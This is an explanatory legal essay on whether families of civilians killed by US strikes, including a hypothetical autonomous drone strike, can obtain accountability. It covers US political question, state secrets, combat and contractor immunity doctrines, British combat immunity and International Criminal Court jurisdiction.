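According to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), Said told reporters that the cause was an "aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". The question of discipline went to the generals in charge of the commands concerned. They recommended none, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their recommendation, according to Baldor's *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (2021).

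Families did not receive more money when the United States found fault. Eight years after shooting down the Iranian airliner, the United States paid to settle a case brought by Iran, without admitting liability. The smallest payments per death went to the Kunduz families, although Kunduz was the only one of the three attacks in which a US commander found breaches of the law of war. The Pentagon promised a condolence payment after the Kabul strike, but The Intercept's *The U.S. Still Owes Money to Family of 10 Afghans It Killed* (2023) found that some survivors were struggling in California and had not received it. The family's lawyers told Drop Site News that confidential talks with the government were continuing, and no payment appears to have been made public since.

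### What these cases suggest about autonomous weapons

Three famous American attacks can't show how often armies punish mistakes, but they suggest how inquiries reason when nobody meant to kill civilians. The investigators found many small errors by many people, and senior officers then decided whether any one person's share was bad enough to punish. If the weapon selected its own targets, investigators would also have to consider the engineers, the testers and the officials who approved it, and each person's share would look even smaller. It would also be easier to say that nobody meant to kill civilians, since the supervisor may never have formed a belief about the target.

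Killings by autonomous weapons might be easier to investigate, because investigators can feed a drone's recorded data back into its software and see whether it makes the same mistake. They could not rerun the confusion aboard the *Vincennes*. With such a test, they could trace a death to a design fault or to a known weakness that an official accepted. This would help only if the weapon kept the recording and the armed forces were willing to act on the findings. In all three cases, the chain of command handled discipline. An Amnesty International representative objected in *Noema* that nobody should ask an organisation to police itself.

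### One family's claim

A family that distrusts the military's inquiry can go to court. Suppose a US Air Force drone patrols a road in a country where the United States is fighting an armed group. The drone selects and attacks lorries that match the group's rocket launchers, while a supervisor watches and can cancel each attack. It destroys a lorry loaded with steel pipes and kills the driver, a well digger. His daughter sues in the United States.

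The daughter can't simply sue the supervisor. Under the Westfall Act of 1988, when someone sues a federal employee for ordinary negligence at work, the United States replaces the employee as the defendant. The person officials call responsible therefore drops out of the case.

### Whether the attack was a political question

Under the political question doctrine, judges decline to decide matters they think the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress. In 1998 US cruise missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan. President Clinton linked the factory to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons, which its owners denied. In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the owners' suit because it would have required judges to decide whether the attack was justified. The court said it could still decide purely legal questions,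 such as whether the government had authority to act. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, agreed that the owners should lose but objected to using the political question doctrine.

The same court applied *El-Shifa* to drones in *bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017). A 2012 strike in Yemen had killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who preached against al-Qaeda, and his relative Waleed, a policeman. Their family asked for the killings to be declared unlawful. The court refused to hear the case because it would have had to second-guess the choice of target. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the decision, added a separate opinion in which she called congressional oversight "a joke" and asked who would check the president's power if judges would not.

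The well-digger's daughter might argue that no official chose to attack her father, so there is no policy choice for judges to respect. The government would reply that officials chose to rely on a machine with a known error rate, and a court following *El-Shifa* would probably accept that reply. Her better argument is that the drone broke a legal limit on the mission, for instance by firing outside the area where Congress had authorised force. A judge could then rule without deciding whether the attack was wise. To prove this, she needs the mission order and the drone's exact position, but the Air Force holds both.

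### Whether the evidence is a state secret

Even if a judge agreed to hear the case, the government could refuse to hand over that evidence. Under *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the head of the relevant department must personally claim the privilege, and a judge must then decide whether disclosure would pose a reasonable danger to national security. If it would, the government can withhold the evidence, however much the other side needs it. In *Reynolds*, a bomber had crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report without reading it first. The government declassified it decades later, and it described poor maintenance and revealed very little about the secret equipment.

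A US court can treat a fact as a state secret even after newspapers have reported it. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a Guantánamo prisoner wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret prison that journalists and a European court had already said was in Poland. The Supreme Court sided with the government, reasoning that the contractors' testimony would amount to official confirmation that the prison was there.

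The daughter's neighbours may have filmed the wreck, but she can't learn from their footage why the software classified the pipes as rockets. She needs the drone's recording and the log of how it classified the lorry. The Air Force holds these too, and has a legitimate reason to keep them secret, because the armed group could learn from them how to fool the drone. A judge could at least examine them in private. In September 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer ordered the government to let the court see its secret legal memo on the strikes against suspected drug boats, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo on 'Cold-Blooded Murder'* (2026). The judge can then assess the government's claim that the memo must stay secret, though the victims' families may never read it.

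### Whether the strike was combat

Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress generally consented to negligence claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but kept the government's immunity from claims arising from the "combatant activities" of the armed forces in time of war.

This exception defeated a suit by relatives of the passengers on Flight 655 in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The federal appeals court in San Francisco did not consider the shootdown a political question, but it dismissed the suit because it held that the fighting in the Gulf counted as a time of war, even though Congress had never declared one. The court reasoned that the exception applied whether the crew had aimed wisely or foolishly and whether the missiles were smart or dumb, and that it would have applied even if the crew had shot down the airliner on purpose. On that reasoning, the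 government would keep its immunity if a drone selected the wrong target.

The daughter would therefore have to show that the patrol was not combat, or that there was no war. The evidence is in the operation's orders, which the Pentagon holds. Even if she obtained it, she would lose, because the same act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, and her father died in one.

Different laws cover deaths at sea. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Burnley v. United States* describes a suit by the families of Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, two Trinidadian men killed in a boat by a US missile in October 2025. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) relies on a statute that lets families sue over wrongful deaths on the high seas. Before that amendment, the United States (2026) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that no federal district was a proper place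 to hear it. According to Just Security's *Can the U.S. Government Be Sued for Wrongful Death*, the harder issues will probably be sovereign immunity and the political question doctrine. The Massachusetts court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

### Whether the company can borrow the government's immunity

The daughter could sue the company that wrote the drone's targeting software, but companies have long argued that they share the government's protection from lawsuits. The relatives in *Koohi* also sued the makers of Aegis and lost, because the court thought holding the makers liable would bring back the duty of care that Congress had removed from combat.

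*Saleh v. Titan Corp.* (2009) extended the protection for weapons suppliers to companies that supply services. Iraqis who said they were abused at Abu Ghraib prison sued two companies that supplied interpreters and interrogators. The appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1, with Merrick Garland dissenting, that nobody could bring ordinary negligence or assault claims against a contractor that took part in combat activities under military command. Congress had written the exception for the government, but the majority reasoned that its purpose covered contractors as well.

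The U.S. Supreme Court largely adopted Garland's view in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), decided 6–3 in April. A Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor at a US base in Afghanistan built a bomb with tools he did not need for his job. He walked around the base unescorted for nearly an hour, then blew himself up, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier disabled by the blast, sued Fluor for poor supervision. The Court held that a contractor is protected only if the military ordered or authorised its conduct. The Army had found that Fluor broke the military's instructions. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) concludes that the decision displaces the broader tests that several appeals courts, including the one in Washington, had used.

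*Hencely* helps the daughter, but it doesn't settle her case. The Court contrasted two kinds of contract. If the government specifies a helicopter's escape hatch in detail, nobody can sue the maker for building it that way, provided the maker warned of the dangers it knew about. If the government orders an air conditioner of a certain power and leaves the design to the company, the company can be held liable for the design. A contract for software that "recognises rocket launchers" resembles the air conditioner contract, and so does one for an off-the-shelf AI model that the Air Force bought without changes. The Air Force put a human on the loop so that someone would be accountable. The company's best defence would be that this military supervisor watched the drone and let the attack go ahead, so the shot was the military's own decision.

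To answer that, she needs the contract's specifications, the test results and any warnings the company gave. The company and the Pentagon hold these records, and the government can step into a private lawsuit to claim they are secret. It did so when former prisoners sued a Boeing subsidiary for helping to fly them to places where they said they were tortured, and an appeals court dismissed that case in 2010. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress could also pass a law restoring the contractors' protection.

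### The Abu Ghraib verdict

One group of foreign victims did win a jury verdict against a military contractor. Three Iraqis sued CACI in 2008 over their treatment at Abu Ghraib. By the time of the trial, only two claims remained, both under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789 for conspiracy to break international law. In 2024 a jury awarded each plaintiff $14 million. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict 2–1 in March 2026, according to Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms Jury Verdict*.

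In June the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that judges may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute. It left open only claims for the offences that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. The Iraqis suing CACI argued that the company had behaved like a pirate because it sought profit through cruelty beyond any foreign state's control (Transnational Litigation Blog, *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I*, 2026). On 28 August the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit rejected this argument and ordered the case dismissed (*Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated*, 2026).

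The court did not find that CACI was innocent or that the jury had misread the evidence. Salah Al-Ejaili, one of the three Iraqi plaintiffs, told the Center for Constitutional Rights (2026) that history would blame the Supreme Court for denying them justice. Only four months earlier, *Hencely* had made ordinary claims against contractors possible again, but the Iraqis no longer had any in their case. The well-digger's daughter should therefore sue the software company for negligence rather than for a breach of international law.

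### Why judges stay out, and when they have not

In his dissent in *Hencely*, Justice Samuel Alito gave the strongest reasons for keeping such cases out of court. He argued that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the Army for hiring a former Taliban member, a risk the Army had accepted to win Afghan support. Lawyers would demand secret documents and cross-examine commanders, and a jury might judge military strategy. *Koohi* adds that soldiers under fire should not have to worry about lawsuits.

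These reasons are much weaker when the dispute is about how a company tested its software two years before the war. They also support different remedies. Judges could protect secret documents by reading them in private, whereas concern for soldiers under fire is a reason to make the state pay instead of the individual, as Crootof proposes in *War Torts*.

American courts have reviewed wartime acts before. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), a navy captain had followed orders to seize a Danish ship during an undeclared naval war with France. The Supreme Court found that the orders went beyond what Congress had allowed and made the captain pay the owner, although he had acted in good faith. Congress later reimbursed him. In *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1852), the Court upheld a judgment against a colonel who had taken a merchant's goods during the war with Mexico. The majority in *Hencely* cited both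 cases to show that war does not by itself keep such claims out of court.

Most of the modern examples concern prisoners. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a US citizen the military had captured in Afghanistan could challenge his detention before a neutral decision-maker. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), it ruled that President Bush's military tribunals at Guantánamo broke US military law and the Geneva Conventions. Both men were alive and in American custody, so a court could order the government to do something for them. The judges did not have to decide in either case whether an attack was lawful. In 2014, a federal judge in Washington held that the political question doctrine did not bar a suit by the families of three US citizens killed by drone strikes in Yemen, but dismissed it because no law gave the families a remedy.

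### Combat immunity in Britain

British courts have a similar doctrine, combat immunity, under which the armed forces owe no duty of care in the heat of battle. The UK Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Smith v. Ministry of Defence* (2013). Some of the claims arose from a 2003 incident in Iraq in which one British tank fired on another, killing two of its crew. The claimants argued that the ministry should have fitted equipment that identifies friendly vehicles and trained crews better to recognise them. Families of soldiers killed in lightly armoured Land Rovers also sued. The court let the claims go ahead by four votes to three. It held that the immunity covers actual or imminent fighting and does not automatically extend to earlier decisions about training and equipment.

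The decision applies well to autonomous weapons because so many of the important choices about them come before the fighting. If a British robot killed a British soldier whom its software had not learned to recognise, the soldier's family could sue over the training data and the trials. An American soldier's family could not sue the US government in the same situation, because a 1950 Supreme Court ruling bars claims for injuries in the course of military service. They could sue only the contractor, as Hencely did.

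British law offers a foreign civilian's family less than *Smith* suggests. Foreigners did win in *Bici v. Ministry of Defence* (2004), where a judge rejected the ministry's plea of combat immunity and held it liable after British peacekeepers in Kosovo shot at a car full of people who posed no threat. But in 2017 the UK Supreme Court held that foreigners could not sue in tort over detentions that government policy had authorised during operations abroad, and the ministry could argue that the ruling also covers drone strikes. A 2021 law also generally bars claims over deaths in overseas operations after six years, and the well-digger's family might need most of that time to find out which country's drone it was.

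### How far the International Criminal Court can reach

The International Criminal Court tries individuals, not states or companies. It can try crimes committed on a member state's territory or by a member state's nationals, and the UN Security Council can refer other situations to it. The United States is not a member and can veto a referral. But if the well-digger died in a member state, the court could in principle try an American for killing him.

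Prosecution at the International Criminal Court would be very difficult. A prosecutor would have to prove intent and knowledge, which requires evidence of what the supervisor saw and believed, and the Air Force holds the logs and employs the witnesses. The court takes only cases that are grave enough, and one mistaken strike may not qualify. It must also decline a case if a state has genuinely investigated and decided not to prosecute, so an inquiry like the one into the Kunduz strike could prevent a prosecution. In 2020 the court's prosecutor closed an examination of British conduct in Iraq on similar grounds. The prosecutor found reason to believe that British soldiers had committed war crimes, but could not conclude that Britain had shielded them from justice.

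Afghanistan was a member of the International Criminal Court when the United States bombed Kunduz and Kabul. In 2020 the court's judges authorised an investigation there that could include US forces, and the Trump administration imposed sanctions on the prosecutor. The next prosecutor decided in September 2021 to concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State, citing limited resources. Iran is not a member, so the court can investigate the school strike in Minab only if Iran accepts its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council refers the case.

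The largest payment in any of the three cases followed a suit at a different court in The Hague, the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. Iran sued the United States there over Flight 655, and the two governments settled before the court ruled. The well-digger's daughter could not bring a case there herself. Her government would have to be willing to sue the United States and find a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction. Iran relied partly on a 1955 friendship treaty, which the United States announced in 2018 that it was ending.
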